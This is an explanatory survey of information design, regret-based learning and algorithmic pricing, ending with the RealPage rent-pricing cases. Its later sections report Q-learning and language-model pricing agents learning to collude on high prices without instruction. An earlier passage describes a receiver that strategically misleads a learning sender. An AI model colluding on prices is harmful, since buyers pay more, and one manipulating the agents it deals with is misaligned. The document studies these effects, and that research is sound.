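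A sender can also fail because it misjudges what its receivers believe. Suppose the professor thinks the department believes 34% of students are strong, but it actually believes 33% are. He recommends 51.5% of weak students, slightly more than the 49.3% the department would accept, so it hires nobody. *Information Design with Unknown Prior* (2024) warns that the best policy for one belief can fail for a very similar one. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) adds a margin to the obedience constraints, which lowers the sender's payoff roughly in proportion to the error the margin guards against. If the professor recommended only 45% of weak students, his payoff would be 0.63 instead of the maximum 0.66, and the department would keep hiring as long as its belief was at least 31%.

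The sender can learn the receiver's belief from the receiver's actions. If the department hires a recommended student when the professor recommends half of the weak ones, it must believe that at least a third of students are strong. If it refuses when he recommends three-quarters of the weak ones, it must believe that fewer than 43% are strong. Each test narrows the range of beliefs the department could hold. The task is harder when receivers have outside sources that the sender can't see, a problem that *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) addresses.

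A receiver that knows about the tests can mislead the sender. The department could refuse a student it would gain by hiring, to make the professor think it is more pessimistic than it is and write more honest letters from then on. *Learning to Design Information* (2026) studies a sender that learns from such a receiver, and argues that the sender can learn successfully only if the receiver values later rounds less than the current one. Otherwise the receiver loses little by refusing compared with what it gains from better letters later.

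Receivers may have to work out the sender's policy from a limited number of past signals. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) finds that a sender then does better by relying on fewer signals and making the best response to each one more obvious. In its safety example, the policy designed for receivers with 100 samples relied on fewer signals than the policy that is best when receivers already know it.

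### Whose payoffs the governor counts

A sender pursues whatever reward its operator gives it. Lin and colleagues point out that an operator can train a sender to maximise the sum of its own and the receiver's payoffs. Maximising that sum would not protect the hiring department, because the sum is the same whether the professor is honest or recommends half of the weak students.

Chen and colleagues' governor counts the payoffs of all the agents, which make up the total welfare in their game because nobody else is affected. In a market, agents' actions often affect other people too. Heydari warns that agents can raise profits for the people they represent while making consumers worse off, so more cooperation does not necessarily lead to a better outcome.

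The two sellers' agents from earlier show the problem. Each earned 16 by bringing 4 units to market. If both bring 3, each earns 18, but either could then earn 20 by bringing 4, leaving the other with 15. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a governor that rewards the agents' total score would steer both toward bringing 3. Their joint profit would rise from 32 to 36, but the price would rise from 4 to 6, and the buyers' gain (what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay) would fall from 32 to 18.

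## What learning rules guarantee about equilibrium

Persuasion theory assumes that the agents have already found an equilibrium, but the professor and the hiring department had to reach one by learning, perhaps because they had no alternative. A *Nash equilibrium* is one in which the agents choose independently of one another. Hartline explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium in every two-player game in a reasonable time. An agent can instead adapt to what has worked so far. What this achieves depends on the agent's *regret*, which is how much higher its payoff over its history would have been if it had followed the best alternative rule in a given class.

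### Two kinds of regret

Suppose an agent sells one item a day and chooses among three markets. The table shows what the item would have earned in each.

| Day | North | East | West | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | North |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 6 | North |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | East |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | East |

The agent earned 18. *External regret* compares this total with what the best single action would have earned. Selling in West every day would have earned 16, so the agent has no external regret. *Swap regret* compares the total with what the agent would have earned under the best rule for replacing one action with another every time it took the first. Replacing North with West would have earned 22, so the agent's swap regret is 4, or 1 a day.

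Write u<sub>t</sub>(a) for what action a would have earned on day t, and a<sub>t</sub> for the agent's choice. The two measures are then

external regret = max<sub>b</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> [u<sub>t</sub>(b) − u<sub>t</sub>(a<sub>t</sub>)]

swap regret = max<sub>φ</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> [u<sub>t</sub>(φ(a<sub>t</sub>)) − u<sub>t</sub>(a<sub>t</sub>)],

where b is a single action and φ assigns a replacement to each action. "Always West" is one such φ, so swap regret is never smaller than external regret. With only two actions, an agent that has no external regret has no swap regret either.

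A learning rule has *vanishing* regret if its average regret per round falls towards zero whatever the payoffs are. Always picking the action with the highest total payoff so far doesn't achieve this. Suppose action 1 has a payoff of 0 in odd rounds and 1 in even rounds, and action 2 has the reverse. An agent that breaks ties in favour of action 1 gets 0 in every round, while sticking to either action would have given it 1 in half the rounds. Every deterministic rule has a similar weakness.

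A rule called *exponential weights* avoids it by choosing actions at random, with higher probability for those that would have earned more in the past. With k actions, n rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, Hartline gives a version that keeps average external regret below 2√(ln k / n). For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.03. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to turn any rule with vanishing external regret into one with vanishing swap regret.

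### From low regret to equilibrium

Suppose every agent in a repeated game uses a learning rule that leaves it with no swap regret. A mediator could then pick one past round at random and tell each agent to repeat its action from that round. No agent could gain by replacing a recommended action with another, so every obedience constraint holds and the agents' average play is a correlated equilibrium.

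If the agents are guaranteed only to have no external regret, their average play is a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. No agent gains by committing to a single action before it hears its recommendation, but it may gain by disobeying the recommendation afterwards. For instance, the seller in the table would rather go to West whenever the mediator said "North". For this reason, Fujii (2023), in *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics*, considers coarse equilibria unnatural in most settings.

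Agents with private information need to keep more than one record of how their choices compare with the alternatives. Suppose an agent bids in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The agent privately knows the item's value to it, which is $10 on half of the days and nothing on the others, and a rival always bids $5. The agent always bids $3 and never wins. Bidding $6 every day would have earned $4 on the good days and lost $6 on the bad ones, so a single record for all days gives the agent no reason to change. A separate record for the good days shows that bidding $6 would have earned $4 each time.

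Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games*, study agents that learn separately for each *type*, meaning each piece of private information they might hold. If regret vanishes for every type of every agent, average play approaches a *Bayesian coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which no type gains by switching to a single fixed action. The agents need feedback only about their own payoffs and don't need to know how likely the others' types are.

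Hartline and colleagues show that low-regret agents in auctions like the one above also achieve, on average, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the highest possible welfare, counting the auctioneer's revenue. The result requires that agents' types be independent and that each agent's payoff depend on no type but its own. An informer's signals about a shared state would usually violate both conditions.

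Fujii's model allows related types and payoffs that depend on everyone's types, but its learners must meet a stricter condition. *Untruthful swap regret* also counts what an agent would have earned by acting as if it had a different type, with or without replacing the actions its rule chose for that type. If this regret vanishes for every agent, average play approaches a *communication equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, a mediator asks the agents for their types and then recommends actions, and no agent gains by lying, disobeying or doing both. Fujii also gives an efficient learning rule that makes this regret vanish.

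### What learners can't reach without an informer

Learners can coordinate through their shared history and respond to their own types, but not to a state that none of them observes. In the two-firm investment example with e = 0, a firm that invests without information about the state loses 0.25 a round on average. Firms with vanishing regret so end up investing in almost no rounds, whereas an informer can get each of them to invest 75% of the time.

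The Bayes correlated equilibria that Bergemann and Morris describe include outcomes that learners could never reach without an informer. (Fujii uses the same name for a family of concepts, including communication equilibria, in which the mediator may know less.) Once an informer sends signals, each signal works like a type. If the firms have no swap regret after any signal, their average play satisfies the obedience constraints, so it is an outcome an informer can bring about.

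### What low regret leaves open

Average play need not be a Nash equilibrium. Suppose two drivers choose between two identical roads, each with room for one car. In odd rounds the first driver takes road A and the second takes B, and in even rounds they switch. Neither driver ever has any regret. Each takes A half the time, but if they chose independently at that rate, they would share a road in half the rounds. Their average play is therefore a correlated equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium.

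Play need not settle down either. In another game, two agents each pick heads or tails. Agent 1 wins if the picks match, and agent 2 wins if they differ. Suppose they repeat this cycle:

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | Agent 1 |
| 2 | Heads | Tails | Agent 2 |
| 3 | Tails | Tails | Agent 1 |
| 4 | Tails | Heads | Agent 2 |

Neither agent has swap regret over the cycle. Their average play also matches the Nash equilibrium, in which both pick at random. Yet in every round, the loser would have won by switching. An operator that stops the learning and deploys the agents' latest choices gets the play from one of these rounds, not the average.

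Low regret also doesn't guarantee that agents reach the equilibrium the informer prefers. In the two-firm example with e = 0.2, neither firm regrets its choice if both begin by following the public recommendation or if both begin by ignoring it. Their starting point and learning rules determine which outcome they reach.

### Persuading an agent that learns

An informer can sometimes do better against a learner than against an agent that understands the game. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) studies an informer that makes no commitment and an agent that learns from experience how to respond to each signal. It compares the informer's average payoff with U\*, the most the informer could get by committing to a policy when the agent responds optimally. In the single-agent investment example, where the informer earns 1 per investment, U\* is 0.75.

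If the agent's external regret vanishes after every signal, the informer can get close to U\* by using the same policy in every round. It doesn't need to know the agent's learning rule, but it must leave a margin for the agent's mistakes. Suppose the informer recommends investment in 40% of bad states instead of 50%. The agent then gains 0.05 a round by always following the recommendation. If the agent's average regret is 0.005, it can ignore at most one in ten recommendations to invest, so it invests at least 63% of the time.

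As the agent's regret falls, the informer can reduce the margin. Lin and Chen show that the worst-case shortfall from U\* is proportional to the square root of the average regret, so cutting regret to a hundredth cuts this shortfall to a tenth. When the agent instead understood that the informer had made no commitment, honesty or proof could sustain investment only 50% of the time. A learning agent judges each recommendation by its track record, so the informer can follow a consistent policy instead of making a commitment.

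If the agent's swap regret vanishes, an informer cannot earn more than U\* in the long run by changing its policy over time, even if it knows exactly how the agent learns. This is because we can treat each signal and the agent's response to it as a single, more detailed signal. Such an agent responds almost optimally to these detailed signals on average, so the informer can earn little more than it could by committing to send them. The informer therefore also has little incentive to abandon a policy that already earns U\*.

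### Exploiting a learner that trusts long averages

Vanishing external regret does not give the agent the same protection. Exponential weights and many similar rules are *mean-based*, meaning they rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far is well below that of the best action. Lin and Chen give an example with two equally likely states, A and B, and three actions. The agent's payoffs are below, with the small gain set to 0.01 for illustration.

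| State | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | −1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The informer gains 2 if the agent chooses right in state B, loses 2 if the agent chooses right in state A, and gets nothing otherwise. An agent that responds optimally chooses middle whenever it thinks B is more likely than A, so U\* is zero.

Suppose the informer and the agent play 4,000 rounds. For the first 2,000, the informer sends signal 1 in state A and signal 2 in state B. The agent learns to choose left after signal 1 and middle after signal 2. The informer then reverses the signals without telling the agent.

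Signal 1 now means state B, so middle is the best response to it. But over about 1,000 earlier uses of the signal, middle would have lost 1,000 in total, and making up that loss takes the rest of the game. Left loses its lead of 10 within about ten uses. The agent then chooses right, which has a total of zero, about 990 times. The informer earns about 1,980, or almost 0.5 per round. After signal 2, the agent keeps choosing middle because its early gains still outweigh its later losses, and the informer earns nothing.

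The agent has no external regret after signal 1, since no single action would have earned more than zero in total. But replacing right with middle would have earned it 990, which swap regret counts. The payoff table in Lin and Chen's paper has the informer losing 2 when the agent chooses middle in state A, which would cancel the gain. Their calculation counts this case as zero, and the example works with that value.

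This exploitation is possible only if the learner has at least three actions. With two actions, a learner whose external regret vanishes after each signal also has vanishing swap regret. A firm that only decides whether to invest is therefore safe if it keeps a separate record for each signal.

Minimizing swap regret protects an agent less well if the agent has private information. Lin and Chen cite work on auctions in which the stronger party can still gain much more than U\* by exploiting a learner of this kind. A buyer's agent that knows its own ceiling has such private information.

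Vanishing swap regret does not always protect a group of learners from manipulation. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, imagine several sellers' algorithms facing the owner of an online marketplace. The owner may gain by varying its behaviour over time even if every seller has vanishing swap regret. The paper constructs learning rules that prevent this when all the sellers use them, without requiring the sellers to know the owner's goals. But the sellers must know one another's payoffs and compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. The paper also proves that no fast method can achieve the same protection with vanishing external regret in all games, unless Nash equilibria are easier to compute than computer scientists believe.

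### When all the agents are learning

Many reinforcement learners have none of these guarantees. A simple version of *Q-learning* keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Hartline relates it to the rule of picking the action with the highest total payoff so far. That rule is optimal if each action's payoffs come from a fixed distribution, but it can fail completely when that distribution changes.

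Payoffs shift when several agents learn at once, because each agent is part of the others' environment. Suppose a delivery agent estimates that one road saves it 10 minutes and another saves 5. Other agents then discover the first road, and the added traffic cuts its saving to 2 minutes. If the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result, the estimate takes ten more trips on that road to drop below 5. By then the other agents may have left, which would make the estimate wrong again.

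Rules with vanishing regret work here because their guarantees hold for any sequence of payoffs, including one produced by other learners. But the standard definition of regret assumes that an action affects only the current round's payoff. In a long task, a different action would have led to different situations later, so an agent can't calculate its regret just by replacing one action in the record.

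Independent learners may still do well without this guarantee, because other agents usually pursue their own payoffs rather than choose the worst possible sequence of actions for one learner. But theory alone can't predict where the learners will end up, so researchers have had to run experiments to learn, for example, what prices Q-learning sellers charge.

### Showing language models their regret

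A language model that reads its past results adapts without any fixed learning rule, and those results can include its regret. In the routing study described earlier, all 18 GPT-4o agents would take a bridge in equilibrium, though this leaves everyone worse off. Goodyear and colleagues varied the history that agents read in three ways. It was a full transcript or a summary, it showed everyone's choices or only the agent's own, and it reported either the agent's payoffs or its regret. Regret was how much higher the agent's payoff would have been in each round on the best route, given the others' choices.

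The table shows the average number of agents on the bridge.

| History shown | Own choices only | Everyone's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript with payoffs | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| Full transcript with regret | 17.5 | 9.9 |
| Summary with payoffs | 15.9 | 10.9 |
| Summary with regret | 17.7 | 17.4 |

Play came closest to equilibrium when agents read a summary of their own choices and regret. These agents averaged 17.7, compared with 14.8 for people in an earlier experiment and 13.9 for simulated agents using exponential weights. But exponential weights guarantee good results only in the long run. With three routes and 40 rounds, Hartline's bound still allows an average regret of up to a third of the payoff range.

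This game also makes regret unusually informative. Whatever the others do, an agent saves at least 30 by taking the bridge instead of another route. Its record therefore shows zero regret after every trip over the bridge and at least 30 after every other trip, which nearly gives it the answer. When there was no bridge and the two routes were equally good, showing regret instead of payoffs had mixed effects, but summaries still helped. The less crowded route carried on average about 40% of the agents when they saw summaries and about 15% when they saw full transcripts, compared with 50% in equilibrium.

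An operator that wants low costs would not want agents this close to equilibrium on the bridge. Showing agents their regret helps each of them find its own best reply, but in this game those replies raise the group's costs.

### How close current models come

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones play much better in games that researchers can solve exactly. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) generated new two-player betting games with hidden cards, so that models couldn't have memorised the solutions. In the 27 games it solved, five leading models broke even on average against an equilibrium opponent, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra made 99.1% of its decisions with zero regret, meaning that no other move would have earned more on average against that opponent.

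Breaking even is a weaker achievement than playing the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always picks rock breaks even against an opponent that chooses at random, but it loses every round to one that notices the pattern. Shadarevian and colleagues found a mild form of this weakness in the strongest models, which almost always gave the same answer where equilibrium play would randomise. If a leading model's other moves followed the equilibrium, an opponent in these games could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal from the model's predictability.

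The models had no memory of earlier deals, so the experiment tested reasoning rather than learning. It also tested disclosure. Models won 0.72 more chips per game when they could read an opponent program's exact strategy than when it was hidden (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 1.30). The extra information couldn't backfire as it can in bargaining, because these games are zero-sum and the program couldn't react to the disclosure.

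Good results in well-known games can also come from memory. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) reports that a base model matched the names of games to memorised answers. Giving the model worked examples reduced its success rate in games with two actions per player from 34% to 10%. After training on equilibrium play, models could also handle games of other sizes.

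Developers can train for low regret directly. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) proves that a very small network can learn a rule with the structure of a swap-regret algorithm when trained to minimize swap regret. The proof does not establish whether this carries over to full-sized language models.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) argues that models may not need such training. Kang considers agents that each form beliefs about the others' strategies from past play, draw one possible strategy at random according to those beliefs, and plan against it. Kang proves that such agents eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. The proof requires that the agents' initial beliefs give some weight to what the others will actually do, and it does not cover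 games such as rock-paper-scissors.

Kang reports that simulations with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight model, support the theory in five repeated games. But the agents that planned ahead followed an explicit procedure for sampling strategies and choosing a reply, and they played only against copies of themselves. The results therefore don't show that different companies' models would converge without such a procedure.

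A repeated game also has equilibria that low regret rules out. When the two sellers' agents from earlier both bring only 3 units, either could earn 2 more by bringing 4, so each has a regret of 2 per round. But if bringing 4 would make the other agent do the same from then on, both would earn less in later rounds. So agents that care enough about those rounds can keep bringing 3 in equilibrium, and their buyers keep paying the higher price.

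## Pricing algorithms under three disclosure rules

Pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high in this way without anyone telling them to. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simulated sellers using Q-learning learnt to charge more than the competitive price and to punish each other's price cuts. Economists call this *algorithmic collusion*. High prices alone don't establish collusion, because an algorithm that has learnt badly may also charge too much. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that recent work distinguishes collusion from overpricing caused by poor learning.

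Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing*, use Q-learning sellers to test predictions from information design. Two sellers offer the same good, which costs them nothing to supply. In each round, buyers purchase θ − p units from whichever seller has the lower price p, and sellers that charge the same price split the sales. Demand θ is 6 or 10 with equal odds. The sellers can't observe it directly, but a third party can, and it commits to one of three rules:

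- Under *no disclosure*, it tells the sellers nothing.
- Under *full disclosure*, it tells both sellers the true demand.
- Under *upper censorship*, it always reports high demand as high. It reports low demand truthfully with probability ρ and otherwise calls it high.

### What the best collusion would earn

If the sellers met only once, each would undercut the other until the price reached zero. In a repeated game, they can agree to charge more and to punish any undercutting by charging zero forever. Whether the threat works depends on the *discount factor* δ, how much a seller values profit in the next round relative to the current one. A profit of 1 in every later round is worth δ/(1 − δ) today.

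Without disclosure, the sellers expect demand of 8, and their best joint price is 4. Together they earn 8 when demand is low and 24 when it is high, or 16 on average. A seller that charges slightly less than 4 earns about 16 in that round instead of 8, but loses 8 in every later round. It keeps its price at 4 if 8δ/(1 − δ) is at least 8, which means δ is at least 0.5.

With full disclosure, the best joint prices are 3 when demand is low and 5 when it is high. Joint profit is then 9 or 25, for an average of 17. Undercutting is most tempting when demand is high, because it gains a seller 12.5 immediately and costs it 8.5 in every later round. The sellers can sustain these prices only if δ is at least 0.595.

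Less patient sellers have to charge less when demand is high, so that there is less to gain by undercutting. Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner described such "price wars during booms" in 1986. With the price cut that is just large enough, average joint profit is

9(1 − δ) / (2 − 3δ),

which exceeds 16 only when δ is above about 0.59. Theory therefore predicts that the sellers earn more without disclosure when δ is between 0.5 and 0.59, and more with full disclosure when they are more patient than that.

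### Why censoring helps the sellers

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) prove in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* that upper censorship gives colluding sellers the highest possible profit in games like this one. The table compares the three rules for δ = 0.56 and ρ = ⅔.

| Rule | Price when demand is low | Price when demand is high | Joint profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 4 | 4 | 16 | 10 |
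| Full disclosure | 3 | 1.96 | 12.38 | 18.42 |
| Upper censorship | 3 or 4.5 | 4.5 | 16.5 | 9.25 |

Under censorship, the sellers receive the signal "high" in every high-demand round and in a third of the low-demand ones, so when they receive it they expect demand of 9. Their best joint price is then 4.5, and a seller that undercuts it gains about 10.1 on average. It also loses future profit worth 8.25 × 0.56/0.44 = 10.5, so neither seller undercuts. Knowing less about demand reduces the gain they expect from undercutting, so they don't have to lower the joint price to prevent it.

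In a third of the low-demand rounds the sellers charge 4.5, although they would earn more at 3. They accept this loss because the same vague signal lets them charge 4.5 when demand is high. With many possible levels of demand, the best policy for sellers reveals every level below a cutoff and lumps together those above it, so prices vary with demand only below the cutoff. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that buyers face higher prices under this policy than they would if the colluding sellers always knew the level of demand. They also find that, for demand like this, the best policy for buyers reveals only whether demand is above or below a cutoff, and that sellers then start a price war whenever demand is above it.

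Their earlier paper, *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, also argues that better information can hurt a cartel by helping its members find more profitable ways to cheat. But the case for censoring depends on the market. If the sellers' products differ and demand is linear, the sellers do best with full disclosure.

### How the algorithms learn

A Q-learning agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s, p), each of which predicts the agent's total discounted profit if it charges price p in situation s. After each round, it updates the entry it has just used:

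new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [π + δ max<sub>p′</sub> Q(s′, p′)],

where π is the profit it earned, s′ is the next situation, and the learning rate α is 0.15. Suppose the old estimate is 60, the agent earns 8, δ is 0.9, and the best estimate in the next situation is 70. The new estimate is 0.85 × 60 + 0.15 × (8 + 63) = 61.65.

The agents choose among 11 prices from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5. Each picks either the price with the highest estimate or a price at random. All its choices are random at first, about half after 173,000 rounds, and about 2% after a million.

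An agent's situation consists of both sellers' last prices, the last signal and the current signal. Without disclosure there are no signals, so the agent distinguishes only 11 × 11 = 121 situations, compared with 484 under the other two rules.

Wang and Ye ran 1,000 sessions for each of 50 discount factors from 0.50 to 0.99. For censorship, they did this for each of nine values of ρ from 0.1 to 0.9. A session ended when neither agent's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 rounds, or after a billion rounds. They calculated the average long-run profit from the strategies the agents had settled on.

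### The reversal

Profits generally rose with patience. Contrary to the prediction, impatient learners earned more with full disclosure than with none, and patient learners earned more with no disclosure.

The same reversal appeared with *logit demand*, a standard model in which products differ and a seller with a slightly higher price still keeps some customers. The reversal therefore does not depend on the all-or-nothing competition of the main experiment.

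Censorship earned more than full disclosure at every discount factor. It also beat a rule that adds noise to reports of both high and low demand. These results appear to support the theory under a lenient test, since Wang and Ye compared full disclosure with the best of nine values of ρ, ranging from 0.1 (almost no disclosure) to 0.9 (almost full disclosure).

The best value of ρ also moved in the opposite direction from the theory, under which the third party should tell the truth about low demand more often as the sellers become more patient. In the simulations, telling the truth more often raised profits for impatient learners and lowered them for patient ones. For very patient learners, disclosing nothing could earn more than any other rule, although in theory the best censorship policy never does worse than disclosing nothing.

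### What the reversal refutes

The predicted profits of 16 and 17 are the highest possible in any equilibrium. The same game also has an equilibrium in which both sellers charge zero in every round, and many with profits in between. If learners come closer to the maximum under one disclosure rule than under another, the rules can rank differently from the prediction without contradicting any theorem. Wang and Ye's results are evidence against using the best collusive equilibrium to forecast which rule will give learners higher profits.

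The learners may not have reached an equilibrium. Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, checked this for agents with the same learning rule, prices and demand levels. Once the agents had settled, Ye forced one to undercut by 0.5, then let both follow their learned strategies until prices returned to normal.

Among pairs that had settled on one fixed price at δ = 0.96, undercutting was profitable in 17% of cases when demand was low and 31% when it was high. At δ = 0.76, Ye ran the test on the most common pattern, in which agents charge less when demand is high, and undercutting was profitable about 55% of the time. Ye suggests that these strategies survive because the agents return to their usual cycle soon after a random price, so they get far more practice with their usual prices than with the alternatives.

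The punishments were also milder than the theory assumes. In the pairs with a fixed price, prices mostly fell to between 0.5 and 1.5 after an undercut and returned to their old level after an average of seven or eight rounds.

### Possible causes

Mild punishment could explain part of the reversal. Suppose sellers charge zero for only two rounds after an undercut, then forgive it. By the same calculation as before, they can collude without disclosure only if δ is at least 0.62, and they earn more with full disclosure only if δ is above 0.80. Fairly patient sellers, with δ between these values, would therefore earn more without disclosure. But this can't explain why the most patient learners also earned more without disclosure, or why impatient ones gained from disclosure.

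Another possibility is that patient learners make poor use of information about demand. When Ye's agents could see demand at δ = 0.96, they settled on the same price for both demand levels in 49% of sessions. This price averaged 2.66 and earned each agent 6.92 per round, out of a possible 8.5. In another 28% of sessions, they charged more when demand was high, but their prices usually differed from each other, so the more expensive seller sold nothing. Those agents earned only 5.86. Agents that couldn't see demand typically earned 7.02.

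However, Ye's agents did not remember the previous round's demand, while Wang and Ye's agents remember the previous signal. When Ye let the agents remember demand, fixed prices became rare and most pairs charged more when demand was high. Wang and Ye's agents could still be losing money by failing to match prices, but fixed prices probably aren't the main cause.

For less patient learners, information can limit a price war. At δ = 0.76, the most common pattern among Ye's informed agents was to charge about 2.11 when demand was low and 1.05 when it was high, which earned each of them 3.38. Those that settled on a single price charged 0.67 and earned 2.37. Ye's uninformed agents earned more than either group, at 3.63, so this pattern does not explain why disclosure helps impatient learners. If informed learners do earn more in Ye's version of the game, it must be at a lower discount factor.

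The size of the table may matter as well. In a long session, each agent makes about 250,000 random choices. Spread evenly across the table, these give about 188 trials per entry without disclosure but only 47 with it. This may affect patient agents more, because their estimates depend more heavily on other estimates. The logit test uses the same number of prices and the same memory, so it doesn't rule this out. A better test would give the uninformed agents a meaningless signal, such as a coin toss, to make their tables as large as the informed agents' tables.

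Disclosure to only one agent had the clearest effect. At δ = 0.76, Ye found that both agents' profits fell to 1.92 when only one could see demand. If the informed agent lowered its price because demand was high, the other responded as if it had been undercut, and prices stayed low regardless of demand. At δ = 0.96, the same change reduced profits only from 6.92 to 6.63.

### Other algorithms and more sellers

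These results may not extend to the software that companies use. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that Q-learning is common in pricing, and cites work in which Q-learning agents that experimented enough did not collude. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), earlier research shows that competitive pricing depends on whether an algorithm learns from what it would have earned at prices it didn't charge. Learners with vanishing regret typically do this, while Wang and Ye's agents learn only from the price they charged.

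*Who Leads and Who Collects* also points out that most such studies have only two sellers, although collusion is harder with more. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, n sellers can collude only if δ is at least (n − 1)/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.9 for ten. Some evidence comes from real markets with two sellers. In German towns with two competing petrol stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did.

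*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) builds on an experiment by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, in which language-model agents also reached high prices without any instruction to collude. A language model doesn't have to fill in a table by trial and error, so the reversal may disappear with such agents if it comes from too little practice in each situation, but it could remain if it comes from short punishments.

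### Rents and shared data

The best-known legal dispute over shared pricing data concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords, partly using private data from their competitors. The US Justice Department and eight states sued it in August 2024. Sugaya and Wolitzky think their model fits the case fairly well, because RealPage knows more about demand than its clients do and gives them recommendations without the underlying data. They have no direct evidence that RealPage withholds the data to discourage undercutting, and a landlord's employee attributed the withholding to concern about accusations of collusion.

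The Justice Department settled with RealPage in November 2025, and a federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). Under the terms described in Mondaq's *2025 Antitrust Round-Up*, RealPage may not market software that uses competitively sensitive data less than a year old or tied to active leases, and a court-appointed monitor supervises the company. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing.

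In October 2026, a Tennessee court approved settlements that pay renters nearly $360 million, according to Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. Some state cases have continued separately. North Carolina's was still active in May, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. California, New York and Connecticut have passed laws on algorithmic pricing. California's law bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade.

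Wang and Ye warn that restricting shared information could backfire by making collusion between patient algorithms more profitable. Their simulations support this only for information about overall demand. Under every disclosure rule, the simulated sellers see each other's past prices, so they can always detect and punish an undercut. But landlords often can't see the rents their competitors charge after discounts. Stopping them from sharing that data could make undercutting harder to detect and so weaken collusion, an effect the simulations don't test.
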